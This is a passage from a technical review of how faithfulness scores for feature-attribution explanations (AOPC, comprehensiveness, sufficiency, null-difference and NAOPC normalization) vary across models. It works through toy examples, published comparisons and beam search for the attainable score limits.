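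*Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared explanation methods on networks that detect vulnerable code. Its fidelity score is the average drop in the predicted probability of a vulnerability when the most important tokens are altered. This resembles comprehensiveness at a single depth. The next table gives the scores for seven altered tokens. SARD is a database of test programs with known weaknesses, and the Fan dataset contains functions from real open-source projects. Gradient × input multiplies each feature by the output's sensitivity to it, and LRP and DeepLift pass the output score backwards through the network's layers.

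| Method | TokenLSTM, SARD | SySeVR, SARD | VulDeePecker, SARD | TokenLSTM, Fan | SySeVR, Fan | VulDeePecker, Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| SHAP | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LRP | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| DeepLift | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
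| Random tokens | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

LIME's score ranges from 0.16 to 0.86. Some of this variation probably comes from the attainable range, since altering random tokens lowers the output by at least 0.10 on SARD but only 0.01 on Fan. Detectors that represent code as a graph had the same problem. One metric for these detectors keeps only the nodes that an explanation selects, and gives the explanation a better score if the prediction stays the same. On Fan, random selections also scored well because the predictions hardly changed whichever nodes were removed.

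Some of the variation may come from the explanations themselves. SHAP scores lower than gradient × input for TokenLSTM on SARD (0.57 against 0.66) but higher for SySeVR on Fan (0.14 against 0.09). Differing ranges could reverse the order of two methods in an average over many inputs, but a real change in their relative quality is a simpler reason for the reversal.

The data do not allow a cleaner separation. Cheng and colleagues scored only the vulnerable code that each detector had flagged correctly, so the detectors were tested on different samples. TokenLSTM reads whole functions, while the other two read selected slices of a program, so seven tokens may be a different share of the input. Cheng and colleagues report average scores without standard deviations, so the sampling noise is unknown. They conclude that fidelity alone is not enough to evaluate explanations because it varies so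 much between detectors and datasets.

### Eleven published comparisons

Edin and colleagues say the findings of the eleven studies that compare AOPC across models "may be misguiding". They did not repeat these studies, and their own experiments used other, publicly available models. How much this affects each study depends on which of its conclusions rely on comparing models.

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, adapt an image classifier so that erasing irrelevant pixels has little effect on its output. They then mask the pixels ranked least important and check how well the classifier still performs. Explanations of the adapted models did best overall. (Edin and colleagues cite this work as an example from sentiment classification, but all three datasets contain images.)

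Part of that advantage comes from the models. In a supplementary test, Bhalla and colleagues used the same correct attributions for three handwritten-digit classifiers and measured how much masking the irrelevant pixels changed their predictions. The change was 0.027 for the adapted model, 0.107 for the original and 0.167 for a version trained with random masking, so the same attributions scored about six times worse on the randomly masked model than on the adapted one.

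Bhalla and colleagues also have evidence for their conclusion that does not depend on this comparison. They measured the overlap between the highest-ranked pixels and the pixels known to be informative, on a scale from 0 to 1. The adapted model reached 0.46 on the digits and 0.82 on chest X-rays, while the best method for the original model reached 0.39 and 0.53. Attributions from the adapted model also generally beat gradient-based ones when both were tested on the original model. But on the digits, a network designed to be interpretable matched the adapted model's overlap, at 0.47, and still did much worse in the masking test. Bhalla and colleagues explain this by the network's sensitivity to the erasure of irrelevant pixels. The evidence that their attributions find informative pixels is therefore stronger than the evidence the masking scores provide for how much better those attributions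 are.

Edin and colleagues' criticism matters less for *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022). Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned BERT on one set of reviews and tested it on that set and two others. They expected explanations to be less faithful on unfamiliar data, but the scores often rose. For a model trained on Yelp, DeepLift's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. Random rankings also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's lead over them was 0.04 on all three datasets. Chrysostomou and Aletras called the higher scores misleading. They had also rescaled the scores using the model's output on an all-zero input, rather than using raw AOPC.

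Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, also compare models to criticise the metrics. They trained some text classifiers on ordinary texts and others on a mixture of ordinary texts and texts with most words removed, and the explanation scores differed drastically between the two groups. They argue that scores for ordinary models partly reflect accidents such as the random seed, because those models were never trained on texts with words removed. Their other main result is that a new search method finds better explanations than its competitors. Different score ranges across models do not undermine this result in the same way, because it compares methods rather than models.

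*EvalAttAI* (2023) compares explanations both within and across models. It reports that only two methods, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, consistently beat a random baseline on all the robust and non-robust image models tested. This result needs only comparisons within each model. The study also aims to relate the faithfulness of explanations to the robustness of the model, which requires a common scale across models.

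The objection is most serious for studies that claim to have made a model easier to explain. Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, add a layer that learns which words matter for a task and restricts the information from the rest. They report that this improves both accuracy and interpretability, and they regard interpretability as a property of the network itself. Edin and colleagues group this study under training strategies, along with Bhalla and colleagues' study and three on language by Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), Li and colleagues (2023), and Xie and colleagues (2024). The remaining three studies, by Liu and colleagues (2022), Sekhon and colleagues (2023), and Resck and colleagues (2024), teach models to explain themselves or build explanations into the architecture.

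A layer like Chen and Ji's could raise comprehensiveness without improving any explanation, because it pushes the classifier to rely on fewer words. The concentrated linear model outscored the spread one for the same reason.

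## Can scores be rescaled by an empty input or a random explanation?

One way to put two models on a common scale is to divide each score by a second measurement on the same model and input. Researchers usually divide by either the drop in output when all features are removed or the score of a random feature ordering. Both take little compute because neither requires searching through the possible orderings, so they also work for long texts and large images.

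### The null difference

Carton and colleagues proposed the empty-input baseline in 2020, while testing rationales, the words that human annotators mark as the reason for a label. In three of their six datasets, the task is to classify a single text: a Wikipedia comment as a personal attack or not (WikiAttack), and a film-review snippet (SST) or a full review (Movie) as positive or negative. The other three (MultiRC, FEVER and E-SNLI) pair a text with a question or a claim. On each dataset, they trained logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM (an older type of neural network for text) and RoBERTa, and scored the same rationales on all four models.

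RoBERTa's worse sufficiency on five of the datasets suggested that the annotators had marked the wrong words for it. But its comprehensiveness was 0.3 to 0.5, much higher than for logistic regression and the random forest, which suggested the opposite. Both results would follow if the outputs of those two models changed less, whichever words were missing.

Carton and colleagues therefore measured how far each model's output falls when the whole text is gone. They call this the null difference:

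NullDiff = max(0, f(x) − f(empty input))

It depends on the balance of classes in the data, on the model's built-in preference for one class and on its calibration. Using their version of sufficiency, for which higher is better, they define the normalized scores of a rationale r as

NormSuff = [Suff(r) − Suff(nothing)] / [1 − Suff(nothing)]

NormComp = Comp(r) / Comp(all words)

Here "nothing" is an empty rationale and "all words" is a rationale that covers the entire text. Both denominators equal the null difference, so the formulas simplify to

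NormSuff = 1 − (drop when only r remains) / NullDiff

NormComp = (drop when r is missing) / NullDiff

Carton and colleagues then clip the results to between 0 and 1. For the toy sentence "a wonderful film", the null difference is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Keeping only "wonderful" lowers the score by 0.15, and deleting it lowers the score by 0.40. The word's normalized sufficiency is therefore 0.75 and its normalized comprehensiveness is 0.67.

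The correction works well on WikiAttack. The annotators highlighted personal attacks, so they usually highlighted nothing in harmless comments. For one such comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", the empty rationale has a comprehensiveness of 0 but a sufficiency of 0.971, which looks almost perfect. The score is high because the model also predicts "no attack" for an empty input. The null difference is only 0.029, and normalized sufficiency is (0.971 − 0.971)/0.029 = 0.

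Dividing by the null difference also made comprehensiveness similar for two classes in FEVER. Before this normalization, removing the evidence against a claim lowered RoBERTa's output more than removing the evidence for one. Carton and colleagues conclude that this gap came from the model's bias. The gap between classes remained in Movie and MultiRC, so bias cannot explain it there.

Comparisons between models gave less clear results. Weaker models no longer tended to have better sufficiency after normalization, but logistic regression now had very high scores on both metrics for SST. Carton and colleagues traced this to the model's low confidence. It often gives probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7, so its null difference is small. The high scores may also be partly accurate, because logistic regression adds up separate contributions from each word. The SST rationales were built to contain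 every strongly worded phrase, so they may well hold most of the evidence the model uses. The normalized scores do not distinguish between these two causes.

The scores also changed during training, although the rationales stayed the same. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept fluctuating. Logistic regression never learned MultiRC, yet its normalized scores on that dataset rose as Carton and colleagues varied the penalty on large weights.

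### Testing the correction on correct explanations

The earlier three-feature example is a cleaner test, since t sets the model's confidence and the attribution is correct for every t. The table shows the normalized scores averaged over all removal steps. Higher is better in the last two columns.

| t | Null difference | Raw comprehensiveness | Normalized comprehensiveness | Normalized sufficiency |
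|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.231 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.482 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

A working correction would give the same value in every row. Dividing by the null difference instead changes the first two models' scores from 0.28 and 0.17 to 0.58 and 0.73, which reverses their order. The less confident model now seems to have the better explanation by comprehensiveness, while the more confident model seems to have the better one by sufficiency.

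Division makes the last drop equal 1 for every model, but the earlier drops still depend on confidence. At t = 4, removing features hardly changes the output until the last one is removed, so the normalized drops are roughly 0, 0.04 and 1. At t = 0.25, they are 0.47, 0.73 and 1, close to the 0.50, 0.75 and 1 computed from the evidence itself.

In log-odds, the correction gives all three models in this example the same normalized comprehensiveness, 0.75, because the mean drop is 3t and the null difference is 4t. This result depends on the features contributing independently to the log-odds, which they rarely do in a neural network.

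Rescaling by the null difference does not correct for the other causes of differing ranges. The spread, concentrated, OR and AND models all output 1 on the full input and 0 on the empty one, so their null difference is 1 and rescaling leaves every score unchanged.

This limits what the correction can do for comparisons like the one in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024). Zhao and Aletras tested five attribution methods in five languages and found that the larger a multilingual model is, the less faithful its explanations are compared with those of its monolingual counterpart. They suspect the gap comes from the tokenizers, which split text into the pieces a model reads. A tokenizer that produces more pieces gives the attribution method more features to rank. This alone can change the attainable scores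 without changing the null difference, as the 36 ignored features did for the spread model.

### Small denominators and clipping

A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. For the harmless Wikipedia comment, with a null difference of 0.029, a change of 0.01 in the output moves the normalized score by 0.34. The same thing happens with circuits, which are subsets of a model's internal components. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports normalized scores of 2.15 and −1.57 for them. If the model is at least as confident on the empty input as on the real one, the null difference is 0 and the ratio is undefined.

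Inputs with small null differences can dominate an average of ratios. Suppose removing the top-ranked words lowers the output by 0.02 on one input and 0.40 on another, and the null differences are 0.02 and 0.80. The ratios are 1 and 0.5, so their mean is 0.75. Dividing the average drop by the average null difference gives 0.51 instead, because the first input then has little weight.

Clipping keeps extreme ratios out of the average, but it also hides real differences. Deleting the praise from a mixed review leaves only the criticism, which can have a lower output than an empty review. Suppose the output is 0.90 for the full review and 0.50 for the empty one. Deleting the words selected by one explanation lowers the output to 0.45, and deleting those selected by another lowers it to 0.10. Their ratios are 1.1 and 2.0, but clipping gives both a perfect score of 1.

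Edin and colleagues found an average upper limit of about 0.8 for one BERT model on short Yelp reviews, which suggests that this happens often. A two-class model that is nearly certain about every review has an average null difference of about 0.5 if it predicts both classes equally often and gives all empty inputs the same probabilities. The best ordering's average drop must then exceed the null difference on many of the reviews. Carton and colleagues found that setting negative drops to zero made little practical difference, but they tested this on raw scores, which don't involve a ratio.

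Another possible denominator is the model's initial confidence, f(x), which for the predicted class can be close to zero only if there are very many classes. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) defines comprehensiveness as the drop in confidence after removing the rationale, divided by f(x). In image classification, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues) describes normalizing AOPC as a way to make it less sensitive to the original confidence, and credits this step to *GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025).

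Dividing by f(x) is stable but corrects little. Scafarto and colleagues divided their deletion curves by f(x), and the effect of confidence remained in the three-feature example. The division treats an output of 0 as the baseline, whereas the null difference uses the output on the empty input.

### Same name, different numbers

Later papers adopted the normalized scores but often changed details, such as what counts as an empty input. Carton and colleagues delete the words and keep the special markers that open a text and separate its parts, while *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* uses a zeroed-out sequence. A model may respond differently to these two empty inputs, which would change every score on the original text. If a paper removes words in one way for the numerator and in another for the denominator, even a rationale containing the whole text might not get a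 comprehensiveness of 1.

The rationales differ too. Carton and colleagues scored one human rationale per text. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization* limited rationales to 10% or 20% of the words, depending on the dataset. Other papers average scores over several rationale lengths.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, print a different formula for normalized sufficiency. They study classifiers trained to agree with human rationales, and use the normalized scores to check six attribution methods. Their formula for comprehensiveness matches the original, but in the one for sufficiency the denominator is 1 − Suff(r) instead of 1 − Suff(nothing). If d is the drop when only the rationale remains, the two versions are

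original: 1 − d / NullDiff

as printed: NullDiff / d − 1

For "wonderful", the original formula gives 0.75 and the printed version gives 3. The printed version has no upper limit, and it is undefined when the rationale contains the whole text, because d is then 0. Yet Ferreira and colleagues plot scores for rationales containing 100% of the words, so the printed denominator is probably a misprint, and the plotted scores probably come from the original formula.

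The printed version would still rank two rationales for the same model and input correctly, since both versions fall as d rises. But its averages would be wrong, because a few inputs with a tiny d would dominate them. With clipping, every rationale that loses no more than half the null difference would get a perfect score of 1. Two papers' normalized scores are therefore comparable only if the formula in the code, the empty input and the rationale lengths all match.

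### Soft variants

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) kept the null difference and changed how the metric removes words. A language model represents each word as a vector of numbers. Soft normalized sufficiency (Soft-NS) keeps each number in a word's vector with a probability equal to the word's attribution and sets the rest to zero. For soft normalized comprehensiveness (Soft-NC), the probability of keeping a number is 1 minus the attribution. Important words therefore lose fewer numbers under Soft-NS and more under Soft-NC, and neither metric needs a fixed rationale length.

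Diagnosticity is the share of cases in which a metric scores a real attribution above a random one. Soft-NC scored 0.529, compared with 0.394 for ordinary normalized comprehensiveness. For sufficiency, the soft version scored 0.462 and the ordinary version 0.349. Choosing at random would give 0.5, so only Soft-NC did better than chance on average. Ties count as failures, which may have lowered the other scores.

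Diagnosticity cannot show whether the null difference makes scores comparable across models. Both attributions in each pair come from the same model and input, so the metric divides their scores by the same number, which does not change which attribution it rates as more faithful.

The soft scores also depend on how large the attributions are. If every word has an attribution of 1, Soft-NS keeps the whole input and Soft-NC erases all of it. Both scores are then a perfect 1, even though the attributions don't distinguish between the words. One of Zhao and Aletras's examples, a news article, fits this pattern. Integrated Gradients scored 0.997 on Soft-NC and 0.962 on Soft-NS, while a random attribution scored 0.003 and 0.315. Larger attributions would raise both scores even if they ranked the words no better.

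*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies this as a bias between attribution methods, because they retain different amounts of the input. It corrects the bias by first transforming the attributions so that the average share retained equals a chosen target. For example, taking square roots turns (0.81, 0.36, 0.09) into (0.9, 0.6, 0.3), which raises that share from 42% to 60% without changing the order. The problem can also affect comparisons between models, if one method produces larger attributions on one model than on another. *Noiser* (2025) adapts the soft scores to text generation, starting from the original formulas without this correction.

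### A random explanation as the baseline

The second type of baseline replaces the empty input with a random attribution. *EvalAttAI* used it to test whether robust image classifiers are easier to explain. The study compared three networks: a standard ResNet18, the same network trained on images with added random noise, and a Bayesian network that carries an estimate of its uncertainty through every layer. It used three sets of medical images and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs on which the networks' accuracies were 84%, 70% and 68%.

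To compare the networks, the researchers divided each accuracy curve by the curve for a random attribution, so that the random line was always 1. They did this for deletion, insertion and their own metric, also called EvalAttAI. Instead of removing pixels, this metric repeatedly adds a scaled-down copy of the attribution map to the image and records how fast accuracy falls. Explanations that make accuracy fall faster count as more faithful.

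Deletion and insertion still gave contradictory rankings after this rescaling. On the standard network, Integrated Gradients ranked first of six methods by deletion and last by insertion, while Grad-CAM ranked last by deletion and first by insertion. Because these rankings compare methods on a single network, dividing all the curves by the same random curve was unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

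By the new metric, no network was easier to explain across all methods and datasets. The Bayesian network did best with plain gradients, the method the study recommends, and the researchers conclude that such networks are more explainable when used with it. They also note that their metric ranks the methods consistently across networks. For CIFAR10, plain gradients and SmoothGrad took the top two places on all three networks. But consistency is weak evidence for a metric, because insertion, which the researchers consider unreliable, also ranked the same method, Grad-CAM, first on all three.

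The random baseline depends on the network. In the new metric, the random attribution is a map of Gaussian noise, and one of the networks was trained on images with Gaussian noise. Adding that map should reduce this network's accuracy less, which raises the denominator and makes its explanations look more faithful, unless the network is equally robust to the attribution maps. The sizes of the attributions also matter, since a map with larger values changes the image more.

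Dividing by the baseline can also lead to a different conclusion than subtracting it. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's study of unfamiliar reviews, DeepLift scored 0.04 higher than random rankings on all three datasets, so by subtraction its explanations are equally good on each. By division they are better on the familiar dataset, where the ratio of DeepLift's score to the random score is 1.33, compared with 1.24 and 1.21 on the others.

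### Using both baselines together

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) combines the random baseline with the fully masked input in a score called RACU (relative area between curves). The paper plots the model's performance as it masks more of the text, once in the order given by the explanation and once in random order. RACU is the area between these two curves divided by the area between the random curve and the performance at 100% masking. An explanation no better than random gets 0, and an ideal explanation, which would bring performance down to the fully masked level immediately, gets 1.

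*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adopts the score because unnormalized areas are not comparable between models such as RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large. It warns that the 0 to 100% scale is valid only for unsigned attributions, because signed ones can identify words whose removal lowers performance below the fully masked level.

The next table applies both kinds of rescaling to the toy models, one input at a time, using the average over all orderings as the random baseline. The first five models have correct attributions, and the OR and AND models have the identical attributions that SHAP gives them.

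| Model | Comprehensiveness | Random ordering | Ratio to random | RACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, t = 0.25 | 0.170 | 0.150 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Three features, t = 1 | 0.278 | 0.245 | 1.13 | 0.10 |
| Three features, t = 4 | 0.173 | 0.171 | 1.01 | 0.005 |
| Spread | 0.750 | 0.625 | 1.20 | 0.25 |
| Concentrated | 0.900 | 0.625 | 1.44 | 0.55 |
| OR | 0.600 | 0.417 | 1.44 | 0.26 |
| AND | 0.850 | 0.833 | 1.02 | 0.06 |

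Dividing by the random score almost removes the effect of confidence between t = 0.25 and t = 1, where the null difference overcorrected. The division fails at t = 4 because the saturated output gives all orderings nearly the same score, so a correct explanation barely beats a random one. The gap between the spread and concentrated models remains. The ranking of the OR and AND models reverses. The AND model had the higher raw score, but random removals affect it almost as much as well-chosen ones, so its explanation now looks nearly worthless.

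RACU does not equalize any of these groups either. Its ideal is an explanation for which the output falls all the way at the first removal, which is impossible for a model that relies on several features. The spread model's RACU of 0.25 is the highest that any ordering of its features can reach, even though the scale ends at 1.

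## Can the best and worst attainable scores serve as the scale?

RACU puts the top of its scale at a score that the spread model cannot reach. Edin and colleagues instead end the scale where the attainable scores end. Their normalized AOPC, or NAOPC, is

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where "lowest" and "highest" are the limits of the attainable range for one model and one input. The worst ordering gets 0 and the best gets 1. As with raw scores, a high value is good for comprehensiveness and a low value is good for sufficiency. This is the formula in the paper's algorithm. The equation printed in its text subtracts the highest score in the numerator, which lowers every result by exactly 1 and is evidently a misprint.

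The table applies NAOPC to the four toy models, using the correct attributions for the linear ones and SHAP's for the other two.

| Model | Attainable range | Comprehensiveness | NAOPC | Sufficiency | NAOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.500–0.750 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Concentrated | 0.350–0.900 | 0.900 | 1 | 0.350 | 0 |
| OR | 0.325–0.600 | 0.600 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.27 |
| AND | 0.650–0.925 | 0.850 | 0.73 | 0.650 | 0 |

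The two linear models now get the same perfect scores. NAOPC also separates two explanations that both had a raw AOPC comprehensiveness of 0.75. The wrong ranking x₄, x₃, x₁, x₂ for the concentrated model now gets 0.73, while the correct attribution for the spread model gets 1.

For the OR and AND models, SHAP's attribution is perfect on one metric but not the other, because no ranking of either model's features is best on both. The gap between normalized comprehensiveness and normalized sufficiency is 0.73 for both models, so a researcher who used this gap to combine the metrics would conclude that SHAP explains both models equally well.

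NAOPC only shifts and stretches the raw score, so it meets Shanklin and colleagues' condition for equivalence and cannot change which of two explanations scores better for the same model and input.

NAOPC does not depend on the output for the full input or the output for the empty input. Every drop is measured from the first, and every ordering ends at the second, so both cancel when one AOPC is subtracted from another. NAOPC therefore depends only on the outputs for partly masked inputs, unlike the null difference, which is computed from just the two outputs that cancel.

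NAOPC is undefined when all orderings get the same score, as in a linear model with equal weights, and unstable when the range of scores is narrow. In the three-feature example at t = 4, the limits are 0.006 apart, so a change of 0.001 in the AOPC moves NAOPC by 0.17.

### Searching for the limits

Edin and colleagues put the cost of their exhaustive search at N! model runs, which rules it out beyond about a dozen words.

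A cheaper exact search is possible, because the output depends on which words are missing and not on the order in which they were removed. Twelve words have 479 million orderings but only 4,096 subsets. After one model run per subset, the highest total of drops on the way to removing a set S is

best(S) = drop(S) + the largest value of best(S without j) for any word j in S

Working from small sets to large ones and taking the largest value gives the upper limit, and taking the smallest value instead gives the lower limit. A 20-word text needs about a million runs. Edin and colleagues' longer samples from SST-2 and from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, have medians of 19 and 20 words, so exact limits are feasible for about half of those texts.

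For longer texts, beam search extends several partial orderings at once and keeps only the most promising. It starts by removing each feature alone and keeps the B removals with the largest drops. It then extends each of these with every remaining feature, adds the new drop to the running total, and keeps the B orderings with the largest totals. This continues until no features are left. A second search, which keeps the smallest totals, finds the lower limit. The two searches together take about B × N² model runs.

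The next table shows the steps of the search for the upper limit on a small model, 0.8 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.2 × x₃, with B = 2. The numbers are running totals of the drops.

| Step | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₃: 0.2; x₁: 0; x₂: 0 | x₃ and x₁ |
| 2 | x₁, x₂: 0.8; x₃, x₁: 0.4; x₃, x₂: 0.4; x₁, x₃: 0.2 | x₁, x₂ and x₃, x₁ |
| 3 | x₁, x₂, x₃: 1.8; x₃, x₁, x₂: 1.4 | x₁, x₂, x₃ |

Dividing 1.8 by 3 gives the correct upper limit, 0.60. With B = 1, the search keeps only x₃ at the first step and finishes with 1.4, or 0.47 after dividing by 3. It misses the best ordering because that ordering begins with a removal that changes nothing.

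This error can only make the range too narrow, because every ordering that the search finds is attainable. The true lower limit of the small model is 0.40, which the search finds even with B = 1. SHAP ranks x₁ and x₂ above x₃ and so gets the best possible comprehensiveness, 0.60. With the limits found at B = 1, its NAOPC would be (0.60 − 0.40)/(0.47 − 0.40), which is 3 when calculated from the unrounded scores. A score outside the range from 0 to 1 proves that the search failed, but the search can also fail without producing such a score. Researchers can at least add the orderings from their attribution methods to the candidates, which takes almost no extra computation.

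To choose the beam size B, Edin and colleagues start at 1 and double it until the limits change by less than a chosen threshold twice in a row. This rule can stop too early. Suppose a model has three interchangeable features that contribute 0.8 as long as any one of them remains, and ten minor features that contribute 0.02 each. The best order removes the three interchangeable features first and has an AOPC of 0.76. But the first two of those removals have no effect, so a narrow beam keeps only orderings that start with minor features. The search returns 0.19 for B = 1, 2 and 4, and the rule stops there. Finding the true limit requires a beam size of at least 151.

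Models trained on AG-News, a dataset of news texts sorted by topic, needed a beam size of 1,000 before the limits settled, while 5 was enough for the other datasets. Text length doesn't explain the difference, since the AG-News texts have a median of 37 words and the Yelp reviews 52. Edin and colleagues speculate that, as in the example above, several features must be removed together before the prediction changes, but they did not test this.

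On the short Yelp and SST-2 texts, beam search with a beam size of 5 gave almost the same rankings of models and methods as exhaustive search. On long texts, the only evidence for beam search is that the limits stop changing. Beam search can often miss the optimum in other interpretability tasks. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes individual neurons by logical combinations of concepts, and compares the combinations found by beam search with guaranteed optimal ones. For one range of activations in the image network DenseNet, 33% of the beam-search explanations were not optimal.

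The search takes a lot of computation even with a narrow beam. For BERT, which has 110 million parameters, an input of 100 features took about a minute on an A100 graphics processor with a beam of 5, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. At that rate, a thousand texts of 512 tokens would take about a week. With a beam of 1,000, a 37-word AG-News text needs about 1.4 million model runs, compared with 37 for the raw AOPC. The same limits can be used for every attribution method, provided that the model, the inputs and the way of masking words stay the same.

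### Effect on the rankings

Edin and colleagues tested NAOPC on twelve public language models with BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2 architectures. Six of the models classify the sentiment of reviews, three classify AG-News texts by topic, and three judge whether one SNLI sentence follows from another. The long-text samples had 400 sentences from SST-2 and 1,000 texts from each of the other four datasets. The eight attribution methods were attention weights, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, LIME, a version of SHAP, single-word deletion and DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through every layer of the network.

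For each dataset, they used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the rankings by raw AOPC with those by NAOPC. This correlation is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
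| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization changed the order of the models much more than the order of the methods. The largest effect was on AG-News, where the comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalization had a correlation of 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. NAOPC cannot reorder two methods on a single input, but the methods' order still changed slightly because the scores are averaged over inputs with different ranges.

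Edin and colleagues write that this pattern is consistent across all datasets, but SNLI is an exception, since the models there kept the same order on sufficiency (1.00) while some methods changed places (0.86). They also write that normalization can "radically change" results, which is truer of sufficiency than of comprehensiveness, where more than nine in ten pairs of models kept their order on the three sentiment datasets. The AG-News figure of 0.25 comes from only three models, and a single swap between neighbours in a ranking of three lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.33. One ranking of three cannot produce 0.25, so the figure must be an average, presumably over the attribution methods.

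These correlations show that the correction matters, but not that the corrected ranking is right, because nobody knows how well each method explains each of these models. Edin and colleagues recommend normalizing except when comparing methods on one model, and they add that they tested too few models and tasks to be sure it is unnecessary there.

Large differences between models remained after normalization. On long Yelp reviews, every method had a clearly higher normalized comprehensiveness for BERT than for RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB. DecompX, the best method, scored 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues hypothesize that attribution methods make simplifying assumptions, such as that features act independently, and that this RoBERTa fits them less well. They say that testing this would require studying the models' internal mechanisms.

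The gap may have other causes. The beam search may have come closer to the true limits on one model than on the other. The two models may also differ in how they map evidence to probabilities or in how they react to masked text, and either difference can change NAOPC.

### Between the ends of the range

Min-max scaling makes two models' scores match for the best and worst orderings, but not for the orderings in between. The three-feature example shows this because its models differ only in confidence. The correct order removes the feature with 2 units of evidence first and scores 1 for every t, while the reverse order scores 0. A third order removes a feature with 1 unit first, then the one with 2, then the other one with 1.

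| t | Order 2, 1, 1 | Order 1, 2, 1 | Order 1, 1, 2 | Average of all orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.66 |

The middle ordering contains the same error on every model, yet its score rises with the model's confidence. The score is 1 − 1/(eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ), so it can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. At t = 4 it is about 0.98, which makes a wrong explanation look almost perfect.

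This ordering has the same pattern in reverse, so its normalized sufficiency equals its normalized comprehensiveness. The model with t = 1 therefore looks better explained than the model with t = 0.25 by comprehensiveness (0.68 against 0.52) and worse by sufficiency, although both have the same wrong explanation.

NAOPC would completely remove the difference between two models if one's outputs were the other's multiplied by a positive number, with or without an added constant. But a change in confidence rescales probabilities nonlinearly, because they saturate near 0 and 1. In log-odds, where the example's features add up, the middle ordering scores 0.5 for every t.

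Interactions between features also change the score expected by chance. A random ordering gets an average NAOPC of 0.50 on both linear models, 0.33 on the OR model and 0.67 on the AND model. A score of 0.60 is therefore better than chance on the OR model and worse than chance on the AND model. Edin and colleagues did not include a random attribution among their eight methods, so their scores of 0.75 and 0.44 for DecompX do not show how far it beats chance on either model.

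Putting 0 at the random average instead of at the worst ordering would give random explanations the same average on every model, but it would worsen the problem in the three-feature example. The middle ordering would then score 0.02 at t = 0.25, 0.27 at t = 1 and 0.95 at t = 4.

Explanations in real studies nearly always fall between the limits, where a difference such as 0.68 against 0.52 can come from confidence alone.

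### Odd reactions to masked text

A search for the best and worst scores will also find inputs for which a model gives anomalous outputs. Suppose the toy classifier for "a wonderful film" gave the shortened text "wonderful film" a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.90. The best ordering would now begin by removing "a", and the attainable range would move from 0.25–0.50 to 0.28–0.62. The ordering "wonderful", "film", "a" would still have a comprehensiveness of 0.50, but its NAOPC would fall from 1 to 0.65.

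This change in the output is real behaviour of the classifier, so the limits correctly describe what removals can do. But the classifier would never normally see such a text, so its response may not reflect how it read the original sentence. NAOPC is fully exposed to this problem because all the outputs that affect it come from partly masked inputs. If an odd response raises the upper limit, it lowers the normalized scores of all methods that do not exploit it. This could explain the low scores of all eight methods on the RoBERTa trained on IMDB as well as the hypothesis about assumptions does.

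GPT-2 may be an example. It has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words with its end-of-text token. On SNLI, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency were similar, so removing the important words first did about as much damage as removing the unimportant ones first. They suspect that end-of-text tokens in the middle of a sentence quickly change the output, whichever words they replace. If so, the limits partly measure GPT-2's sensitivity to a misplaced token, and normalization would stretch the small remaining differences across the whole scale from 0 to 1.

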